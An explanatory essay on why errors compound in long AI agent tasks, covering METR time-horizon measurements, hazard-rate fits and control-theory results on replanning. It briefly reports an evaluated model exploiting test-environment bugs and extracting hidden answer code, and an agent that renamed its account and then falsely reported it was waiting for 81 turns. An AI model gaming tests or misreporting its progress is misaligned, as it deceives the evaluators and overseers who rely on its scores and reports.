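# Closed-loop replanning and error compounding in long tasks

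## Open-loop plans, closed-loop plans and the argument for replanning

Closed-loop replanning means doing part of a long task, looking at the result, and making a new plan for the rest from the state actually reached. Navigators and control engineers have long worked this way, and so do most AI agents today. It is a remedy for error compounding, in which failure or deviation grows with the length of a task because errors add up or cause further errors. An agent that carried out a thousand steps without checking the results would probably fail even if it were very good at each step. People who expect AI systems to handle very long tasks reply that nobody works without checking, and that a long task with frequent checks is closer to many short tasks in a row. The strength of this argument depends on the checks.

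### The terms

An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that chooses actions toward a goal and gets some information back about their effects, such as a ship's navigator or a doctor adjusting a dose. Most current AI agents combine a large language model (a system that produces text, including computer commands) with software that carries out the commands. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call that software the harness in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. It builds the model's input, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. In their notation, a run starts in state $x_0$. The agent takes an action $a_0$, observes the result $o_1$ and is then in a new state $x_1$, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, and $x_t$ is the state of both the agent and its surroundings at that time. The agent sees only part of this state. A step is one action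 together with the observation that follows.

The horizon is how far ahead a task runs or a plan looks, in steps or in time. Steps are an awkward unit because many of them may change nothing. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the failure. Errors also inflate the count, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses human time instead. Its 50% time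 horizon, set out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions that the agent settles in advance and carries out without looking at the results. A boiler on a timer runs open-loop because it heats for two hours whatever the temperature of the house. With a thermostat, it runs closed-loop. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback*, a chapter of a control textbook, distinguishes the two by whether the controller measures the output it controls and uses the measurement to decide what to do. In symbols, following the textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming*, an open-loop action depends only on the time and the starting state, $a_t = f(t, x_0)$, while under a feedback policy it depends on the time and the current state,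 $a_t = \mu(t, x_t)$.

Replanning is one way to get closed-loop behaviour from open-loop plans. The agent makes a plan from its current state, carries out part of it, observes the result, and makes a new plan for the rest of the task. Between observations it runs open-loop. Each observation is an intermediate signal, meaning one that comes before the end of the task and bears on whether the task is going well, such as a failed software test, a blood pressure reading, or a lighthouse on the wrong side of the ship.

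Nearly all AI agents are closed-loop in this formal sense. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes a loop in which the model picks an action based on the context the harness has built, and the harness adds the resulting observation to the next state. The agent waiting for Alex Turner had that structure too, yet it kept waiting after two observations showed evidence that something was wrong. Closing the loop gives an agent the chance to correct itself but does not guarantee that it will.

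### Why blind plans fail

Suppose a task has $N$ steps, every one of them must succeed, and each succeeds with chance $p$. Then the whole task succeeds with chance $p^N$. At $p = 0.99$ this comes to about 37% over 100 steps, and it falls below one half at 69 steps. The number of steps an agent can manage at even odds is

$$N_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

so it is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate: 7 steps at $p = 0.9$, 69 at $0.99$, 693 at $0.999$. The same curve has an optimistic side, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* emphasises. A gain in single-step accuracy that looks marginal on a short test can mean a very large gain in the length of task a model can finish.

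The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and real tasks often violate this. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent has understood the task and never errs, while in the other half it has misunderstood and errs on 2% of steps. The average error rate on the first step is still 1%, yet about 62% of runs now get through 69 steps. The runs that misunderstood the task drop out, so the hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) falls as the task goes on. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post that draws on its writer's time at METR, mentions a falling hazard rate in fits to AI agents. It also describes a mechanism that could raise the rate: a model that sees its own mistakes earlier in the text may start to act like an agent that makes such mistakes.

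The formula also leaves out recovery, which is noticing an error and restoring a state from which the task can still succeed. For the replanning argument this omission matters most. Let $r$ be the share of errors from which the agent recovers. The chance of a fatal error at each step drops from $1-p$ to $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the length the agent can manage at even odds grows by a factor of about $1/(1-r)$. If an agent that errs on 1% of steps recovers from nine errors in ten, it gets to 693 steps instead of 69, with no improvement at all in how often it slips. (This treats repairs as free. They take steps of their own, and the agent can botch them.)

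### A ship that checks its position

Deviation can also grow smoothly, without any single step failing. If a ship heads for a port 100 km away with a steady heading error of 1 degree and nobody corrects the course, it ends up $100 \times \sin 1° \approx 1.7$ km from the port.

If the navigator instead checks the ship's position every kilometre and re-aims, with the heading still 1 degree out on every leg, the miss at the end depends only on the last leg. An error of 1 degree over 1 km is about 17 m. This works even if the navigator doesn't know the compass is faulty. The error per kilometre is the same as before, but each correction keeps it from accumulating.

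Correction limits the error that the agent measures and steers by, but other errors can grow in the meantime. If the navigator points each new heading at the port, the ship drifts about 650 m from the straight course before coming back, and is farthest from it a little past the halfway point. If each heading points at the next mark on the charted line, the ship stays within about 17 m of that line. Both ships arrive equally close to the port, but only the first could hit a reef 300 m off the line.

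### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the replanning argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that carries out a long task as an open-loop plan will probably fail, because errors compound over the length of the task.
2. Real agents need not work that way. They can observe intermediate results and replan from the state they have reached.
3. An error that the agent corrects soon after making it does not carry over into the rest of the task.
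4. So a long task, carried out in closed loop, amounts to a series of short tasks with a check at the end of each.
5. The agent is reliable on short tasks.
6. Therefore the agent can be reliable on the long task too, and length alone is no reason to expect failure.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the fifth has to be measured task by task. The fourth follows from the second and third only if short tasks that each pass their check together complete the long task, and they may not. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) describes language-model agents that favour locally appealing actions, even when the state and the evaluation signals are explicit, which leads to failure much later. According to the paper, a coherent planner needs replanning, explicit lookahead and some way to pass the value of later outcomes back to the early choices that lead to them. For example, a chess player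 who re-evaluates the board after every move, but only by counting pieces, will still walk into traps.

### Five conditions

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, and each holds only under certain conditions. Premise 2 requires an observable signal that is accurate and arrives in time. Premise 3 requires the agent to notice what the signal shows and respond well, and the mistake must still be reversible.

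Replanning is limited by the quality and timing of the feedback signal. In fog, with no landmarks or satellite fix, the ship's navigator has no position from which to correct the course, however often he re-aims. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) introduces a method for finding and fixing the part of an agent's plan that keeps spreading errors, and gives the absence of intermediate error signals as the method's limit. A false signal is arguably worse than none. If every fix is 500 m too far east, the ship will end up 500 m from the port, however often the navigator takes a fix. Feedback also brings in sensor noise and can make a system unstable when the designer uses it badly, as FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a page from a control textbook's companion site, points out. Even a perfect fix is too late if it is the only one and comes at kilometre 100, when the voyage is over and the ship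 has missed the port by 1.7 km.

Language models do not respond to feedback as automatically as a competent navigator does. In the first experiment of *GAVEL* (2026), two compact models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote complete plans for long tasks, and the plans succeeded on 21.8% and 41.2% of tasks. When a checker returned invalid plans with the failure reported, so that the model could replan, success rose to 55.4% and 76.4%. Assuming the tasks that had succeeded at first still did, replanning rescued only about 43% of the smaller model's failures and 60% of the larger one's, even though the models were told explicitly what was wrong. A variant that repaired plans with a graph, without consulting the model again, beat the smaller model's own replanning by 12.3 percentage points.

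*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* claims that error recovery is a property of the controller that the harness implements, not of the model. The graph repair result supports this, since the same model did better with a better harness. The gap between the two models under the same feedback scheme counts against it. Both the harness and the model seem to matter, and the 2025 METR paper likewise attributes the growth in time horizons partly to models that adapt better to their mistakes.

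The last condition fails when accurate feedback arrives too late to prevent the damage, as when a ship gets a position fix after it has struck a reef. Software agents can also do lasting damage before they get feedback. Wang and colleagues note that restoring the waiting agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account it renamed. They add that, under current rollback frameworks, a restored agent can repeat actions it has already committed, including payments.

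An error goes uncorrected if any one of the five conditions fails, so $r$ is the product of five chances. Say each condition holds 90% of the time, given the ones before it. Then $r = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and an agent that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of getting through about 169 steps, up from 69 without correction. The gain is real but much smaller than "many short tasks in a row" would suggest. $r$ also cannot exceed the chance that the weakest condition holds. If one error in ten is irreversible, $r$ is at most 0.9, and better sensing or judgement cannot stretch the horizon more than about tenfold unless the agent also makes fewer errors or avoids the irreversible ones. These numbers are illustrative, but any real case has the same structure.

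### Why the argument matters for advanced AI

Much of the debate about advanced AI is about whether skills learned from quick feedback could make a model competent at slow, strategic tasks. Developers can easily train a model on work they can score within minutes or hours, but the results of a company's strategy or a diplomatic campaign may take years to appear. In an exchange under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo expected developers to train good reasoning on tasks with short feedback loops and then transfer it to tasks with long ones. Paul Christiano thought many plausible models would generalise from horizons of 100 days to 10,000 days, which was roughly why he feared that trained systems would plan further ahead than anything in their training. They disagreed mainly about which goals such a system would have.

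In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra suggests the transfer could work because human projects seem to get more decomposable the longer they are, so very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour. Others doubt it, including Barak and Edelman, who expect in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that AI's advantage will shrink as horizons grow. Measurements have not yet settled the question. METR (2026) says it is unclear what a three-year time horizon would mean, because its own tasks are self-contained while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

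The boldest forecasts are for tasks where the five conditions are easiest to meet. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, at the end of 2026, AIs would have 50% time horizons of years to decades on software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need little new thinking. It expected time horizons at 90% reliability to be more like hours or days.

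Whether short-horizon skill adds up to long-horizon competence matters for safety as well as usefulness. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the danger from training on outcomes depends on whether the training environments have horizons long enough to reward an agent for acquiring resources and power. If short-horizon skill does add up, developers could obtain strategic competence without training in such environments, which would weaken one route to misaligned goals. But a system could also become capable of long campaigns before anyone had tested it on one.

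## What measurements show about failure on longer tasks

If checking and replanning work, an agent's success rate should fall more slowly with task length than the blind-plan formula $p^N$ predicts. Several groups have measured this decline. Their results look encouraging, but most of the data compare different tasks of different lengths, so they mix what happens to an agent during a task with differences between tasks.

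### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a horizon at 80% reliability as well as at 50%. To estimate them, METR collects tasks that a program can score, 170 of them in the 2025 version and 228 in the version of January 2026. Each task gets a human time, which METR either measures by having skilled people do the task or estimates. METR then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

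$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. At $\beta = 1$ the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is almost exactly what $\beta = 1$ implies.

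The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually much faster. METR also tests each task at only one length. Its four-hour tasks are different from its one-hour tasks and may be harder per hour as well as longer.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate then decays exponentially, $S(t) = 0.5^{t/h}$, where $t$ is the length of the task and the half-life $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting through the first day, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

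Ord's model uses the $p^N$ formula with human minutes in place of steps. He judged by eye that it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. The model predicts an 80% horizon about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. That inference seems weak even if the hazard rate is constant, because an agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors throughout a task also fails at a constant rate, which is a tenth of the rate if it repaired none.

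In METR's data, human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant chance of failure per unit of time would predict. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of less than 1% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph combined results from people of different ability.

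### The Weibull fit

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change with task length:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{(t/h)^k}$$

At $k = 1$ this is Ord's half-life. Below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, and Ord withdrew his hypothesis on 4 February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He put $k$ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. (Hamilton's range for the leading models was wider, from 0.6 to 0.9.)

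The shape matters a great deal away from the 50% point. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the formula gives these success rates:

| Task length | $k = 1$ (constant hazard) | $k = 0.6$ (AI agents) | $k = 0.37$ (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

An agent with a lower $k$ does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. The worse performance on short tasks is especially a problem for anyone who needs high reliability. With $k = 1$, this agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds, but with $k = 0.6$ only on tasks of up to about 3 seconds.

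Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Both horizons are extrapolations, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. He also reports that the Weibull's shape parameter $k$ hardly changed as models improved, and that progress came from a lower hazard rate at every task length.

### Why a falling hazard does not prove recovery

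When $k < 1$, agents that get through the first hour without failing are less likely to fail in the second. One possible explanation is that they notice and fix their mistakes, which would suggest that replanning helps. Hamilton leaned towards this explanation and suggested that humans, whose $k$ is lower, correct errors better.

An agent that never recovers from errors can produce the same curve. Suppose its failure rate is constant within each task but varies between tasks with their difficulty. Its half-life is 3.4 hours on 45% of tasks, 34 minutes on another 45%, and one minute on the remaining 10%. Overall, it succeeds on 84% of 6-minute tasks, 50% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks, which matches the $k = 0.6$ figures from the table to the nearest percentage point. The average hazard falls with length, as it does when the agent understands the task in some runs and misunderstands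 it in others.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves more generally that any METR curve with $\beta \leq 1$ could come from a mix of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve could arise even if the hazard rose within every task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because the curve is the same in each.

Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish differences in difficulty between tasks from a hazard that falls within each task. If each task's hazard is constant, two independent runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, since the agent has to survive two hours of work either way. The same is true for any mix of such tasks. In the example above, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 34% of the time. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard and the hazard fell within each one, the figure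 would be 25%. Runs that agree more often than chance allows are therefore evidence that the tasks differ in difficulty.

Zhao cites a count of METR's runs by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Applying the full test to METR's data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the 2025 data, the intervals lay entirely in the range for a rising hazard. In the larger 2026 data, the same was true for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of the ten when Zhao included only tasks that people had actually timed.

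The test assumes that separate runs are independent, that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and that a task that takes a human $t$ minutes behaves like the first $t$ minutes of a longer one. These assumptions can't be checked with METR's data. If the last one is false, a rising hazard may only mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao's work is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code. It gives good reason to stop inferring recovery from METR-style curves, but weaker reason to believe that agents get worse as they go.

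### Does success fall faster than the blind formula predicts?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, claim that it does, which appears to contradict Hamilton's result. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, sorted by estimated human time. They ran each model three times on each task with each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, the mean success rates were as follows.

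| Human time | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% |

Their case for faster-than-geometric decay rests on two examples. They treat tasks in the second group as twice as long as those in the first, and tasks in the third group as four times as long. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of tasks in the first group, so geometric decay predicts $0.758^4 \approx 33\%$ for the third group, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12.1% of tasks in the second group, compared with a prediction of 28.6%.

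These examples aren't typical. Under the same rule, eight of all ten models did better than predicted on the third group, and the average was 50.5% against a predicted 46%. On the second group, six of the ten did worse than predicted, one of them only slightly. So the evidence is mixed even by the paper's own rule.

The multiples of two and four are also much too small if length means human time. Every task in the longest group takes people at least 24 times as long as any task in the shortest. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so a constant hazard per human minute would give a success rate of at most 17% on the longest, but the actual rate was 79.8%. In human time, the unit Hamilton used, *Beyond pass@1* therefore agrees with him that success falls more slowly than a constant hazard implies. Most of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of multiples. Mixed difficulty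 is a problem here too. Document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering and from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than the geometric rate because errors are positively correlated, meaning that an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. Correlation alone should have the opposite effect, since errors concentrated in some runs leave more of the other runs free of error. For success to fall faster than the geometric rate, later steps have to be more error-prone than earlier ones.

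*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer to testing that by varying the number of steps within one kind of task. In one family of tasks, the agent follows a hidden chain in which each tool call reveals the next link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of 2 and 4 links, 87% of the time at 8, and 13% at 16. If the chance of failure at each link were constant, 87% at 8 links would mean about 76% at 16. However, the models are old and mostly small. The published rates for this task are also all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 runs. Across all the task families, a geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

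Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But a hazard rate is measured only over runs that haven't failed yet, and this average includes steps taken after the first error. Since the agents rarely recovered from an error, the average would fall even if the hazard rate were constant.

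### Comparing a long task with its own parts

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner approach: measure an agent's performance on each stage of a long task separately, then check whether it does as well on the whole task as those results predict.

The evaluators first split the task into stages that a test can check, such as finding a bug, changing a data model and updating the code that uses it. They start the agent at each stage from a prepared checkpoint where the earlier stages are already done, and measure its chance $q_i$ of passing stage $i$. If every stage is necessary and they follow a fixed order, the predicted success on the whole task is the product of these chances. The evaluators then let the same agent, with the same tools and prompts, attempt the whole task from the beginning. The horizon residual compares the two:

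$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad \Gamma_H = \ln \frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

In their example, an agent has to make four repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time, so its predicted success rate on the whole job is $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. If the agent finishes the whole job 41% of the time, the residual is zero, and the low score is ordinary error compounding. If it finishes 10% of the time, the residual is about 1.41, and something about the long run is making the work harder. The agent might have damaged the code with its earlier edits or lost track of the goal. A negative residual means that the agent does better on the whole job than predicted from its separate stages, perhaps because it goes back and repairs earlier failures.

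This makes the replanning argument testable. If a long task amounts to a series of short tasks, the residual should be about zero. But with a zero residual, the agent in the example would still fail 59% of the time. Replanning can make long tasks reliable only if stages almost never fail, counting any retries within them, or if the residual is negative.

Peng and colleagues present no measurements and know of no study that has carried out the whole procedure. The closest data they cite suggest that the residual is often positive. In ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a chain of bugs in one codebase, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from a correct codebase, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix from the correct codebase. In SWE-Milestone, another benchmark,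 agents scored roughly 80% or higher on separate milestones, but the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. Neither result gives a residual, because nobody has multiplied the separate scores along each chain, but ChainSWE in particular shows that agents' earlier work made their later work harder.

The method also has weaknesses. A checkpoint can reveal part of the solution, since an instruction to update the interface next tells the agent that the interface needs updating. Agents may get more total time when they do the stages separately. Two reasonable ways of splitting the same task could also give residuals of opposite sign, in which case the result would be treated as inconclusive.

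### The latest horizons and their limits

METR first reported that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months, but the more recent doubling time is about four months. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its larger task suite in January, and the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals were wide. For example, METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

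Cheating has made the time horizons of the newest models even harder to estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

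METR has listed other limits. A horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can hand over any task of that length. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software work. Because METR's fitted curve has only two parameters, improving at very long tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

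On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on work that needs judgement, and METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

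Success on real work is lower than these horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. That would put the 50% horizon for this work at about two hours or slightly more by October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from similar data that forecasts based on METR's horizons badly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's numbers are its own estimates and cover only its own tasks, but METR agrees that its benchmark leaves out many of the complications of real work.

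OpenAI's figures also show the flat curve that Hamilton found. Tasks in the longer group are roughly twice as long as those in the shorter group, so a constant hazard would have cut October's 46% success rate to about 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. The agents may be recovering from errors on the longer tasks, or researchers may be choosing which long tasks to give them. Success rates by length aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

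## How feedback keeps errors from growing

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, can show the effect of correcting errors along the way because some of the systems it studies are simple enough to solve exactly.

### One unstable equation

Take a quantity $x$ that should stay at zero, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on someone's palm. A leaning pole falls further, so suppose the tilt grows by 10% per step:

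$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$$

Here $u(t)$ is the correction the person makes at step $t$, and $w(t)$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Without corrections or disturbances, a starting error grows by a factor of $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ over 50 steps.

A fixed plan can cancel a starting tilt that the person knows about, but not an error they don't know about. If the first measurement is off by 1 mm, the pole is off by 117 mm at step 50, whatever pushes the plan contains. Gusts of at most $w$ each can add up to about $1{,}164w$ by then. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) derives the general rule that, in linear systems, a fixed sequence of actions steers the average state but has no effect on the spread around it. A push chosen in advance shifts every possible tilt by the same amount, so it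 doesn't change the gaps between them.

Now let the person look at the pole at every step and push back by 0.6 times the tilt, so that $u(t) = -0.6\,x(t)$. The equation becomes

$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + w(t)$$

and a starting error halves with each step. After ten steps less than a thousandth of it is left. The latest gust counts in full, the one before it counts half, the one before that a quarter, and so on, so all the gusts together never add up to more than $w(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 2w$. This limit is the same after 50 steps as after 50,000.

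A fixed plan could use the same formula, pushing by 0.6 times the tilt the person predicts for each step. The feedback rule instead uses the tilt the person sees, and the results differ only because of this input.

Several things can spoil the feedback rule:

- **The strength of the correction.** If the person pushes back by $k$ times the tilt, the error shrinks only when $k$ is between 0.1 and 2.1. At $k = 2.2$ the pole swings to the other side and is 10% further out each time, which is as bad as no correction. Pushing by 0.6 times a measurement that is two steps old also produces swings that slowly grow.
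- **The accuracy of the measurement.** If each reading can be wrong by up to $v$, the limit on the error rises from $2w$ to $2w + 1.2v$.
- **The force available.** If no push can exceed 1, a tilt of more than 10 grows by more than 1 per step, and no correction can bring it back. Below 10 (and without wind) the person can always recover. The same kind of error can therefore be harmless when the agent catches it early and fatal when the agent catches it late.

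### Plan several steps, do one, plan again

For a system described by one equation, anyone can find a good correction rule by trial and error. This is much harder for a chemical plant with hundreds of variables or a satellite with limited thrust. Instead of writing a rule, engineers often have a computer work out the action at each step by planning. This method is called receding-horizon control, or model predictive control (MPC).

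1. It observes the current state $x_t$.
2. It uses a model of the system to find the sequence of $H$ actions with the lowest predicted cost, where $H$ is the planning horizon.
3. It carries out the first action and discards the others.
4. It observes the state that results and plans $H$ steps again, so the end of the plan moves one step further into the future.

The cost in the second step has two parts:

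$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} c(x_{t+i}, u_{t+i}) + V(x_{t+H})$$

The sum covers the steps inside the plan, and $V$ estimates the cost of everything after the plan ends. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) label these two parts "First ℓ Steps" and "Future".

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the same method "open loop planning", which is confusing because each individual plan is open-loop but the overall behaviour is closed-loop.

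*Time-Constrained Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2025) compares a fixed plan with replanning in a simulation of one satellite docking with another. Thrusts computed in advance docked the satellite when nothing disturbed it. With a small random disturbance at every step, the same thrusts missed, while a controller that kept replanning still docked. The disturbances were all between 0 and 0.0001, so they pushed in the same direction, and a fixed plan that allowed for their average would have missed by less.

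### What replanning guarantees

Replanning from new information does no worse, on average, than the best open-loop plan. The lecture notes *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009) state this result and cite a textbook by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas for the proof. The agent can always keep the rest of its current plan, and it switches only if another plan has a lower expected cost given what it has learned, so replanning can't raise the expected cost.

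This result requires the agent to plan all the way to the end of the task, have the right probabilities for the disturbances, and find the plan that performs best on average over everything that might happen. A common shortcut is to plan for one typical future instead. According to the notes, this can do strictly worse than the best fixed plan, even with replanning at every step. For example, suppose a mountain road usually takes one hour, but one day in ten a landslide blocks it both ahead of and behind the driver, and the trip takes ten hours. The motorway always takes an hour and a half, so taking it is the best fixed plan. A driver who plans for a typical day takes the mountain road and needs 1.9 hours on average. Replanning doesn't help, because by the time the driver sees the landslide, the road is blocked in both directions.

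Even when the guarantee holds, it is weak. The notes describe it as not "terribly exciting", because the best open-loop plan is often very bad when there are disturbances. The agent also plans worse when it ignores its own future corrections. Suppose the pole's tilt must stay below 10 and gusts can reach 1. Without those corrections, the agent calculates that the tilt could reach 11.4 after eight steps, so it can't find any plan that is safe for that long. But the simple rule $u = -0.6x$ keeps the tilt below 2 forever if the pole starts upright. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes controllers that avoid this mistake by including a simple feedback rule in the forecast.

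### How far ahead the planner has to look

In the pole example, a planner needs to look only a few steps ahead, even if the pole has to stay up for a million steps. Suppose each step adds a penalty of $x^2 + u^2$ for tilt and effort, and the planner ignores everything after the end of its plan ($V = 0$). The long-run results are as follows.

| Steps planned ($H$) | Correction | Cost above the best possible |
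|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | unlimited |
| 2 | $-0.55x$ | 5.3% |
| 3 | $-0.678x$ | 0.13% |
| 4 | $-0.699x$ | 0.003% |
| No limit | $-0.703x$ | 0 |

With $H = 1$ the plan ends before the first push has any effect, so pushing appears to take effort for no benefit, and the pole falls over. From $H = 2$ onwards, each extra planning step makes the excess cost about 40 times smaller.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*. They studied linear systems in which the controller knows the next $k$ disturbances exactly, and compared its total cost with that of a controller that knows every disturbance from the start. For MPC over a task of $T$ steps, the difference, called the dynamic regret, is at most of order $\lambda^{2k}T + 1$, where $\lambda < 1$ depends on the system.

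The reason is visible in their formula for the best action. For the pole, it gives

$$u_t = -0.70\,x_t - 0.64\,w_t - 0.25\,w_{t+1} - 0.10\,w_{t+2} - 0.04\,w_{t+3} - \dots$$

Each gust affects the present push only about 0.4 times as much as the gust before it, because the person can respond to later gusts when they arrive. With $\lambda = 0.4$, keeping the regret constant on a task a thousand times longer requires predicting only about four more steps ahead. The bound has the same form if an opponent picks the worst disturbances within a size limit. Yu and colleagues also simulated an object following a figure-of-eight for 200 steps under random disturbances, and the regret again fell exponentially with $k$.

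Lin, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation-based Regret Analysis of Predictive Control in Linear Time Varying Systems*, extended the result to linear systems that change over time, such as a power grid whose share of renewable energy varies. Their bound scales as $\lambda^k T$, which shrinks as the planning window $k$ grows. They also proved that when the window is long enough, bounded disturbances keep the state bounded, as in the pole example, where the limit was $2w$.

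These results need strong conditions:

- The system is linear, and the controller knows how it works.
- Its forecasts are exact for as far as the plan reaches.
- There are no limits on the state or the actions. With a maximum push of 1, for example, the pole can get past the point of no return.
- The controller can steer the system back. Lin and colleagues assume that it can get from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps.
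- The costs are well behaved. Those of Yu and colleagues are quadratic, as in the pole example. Lin and colleagues allow other shapes, but every departure from the target must cost something straight away, and more the larger it is.

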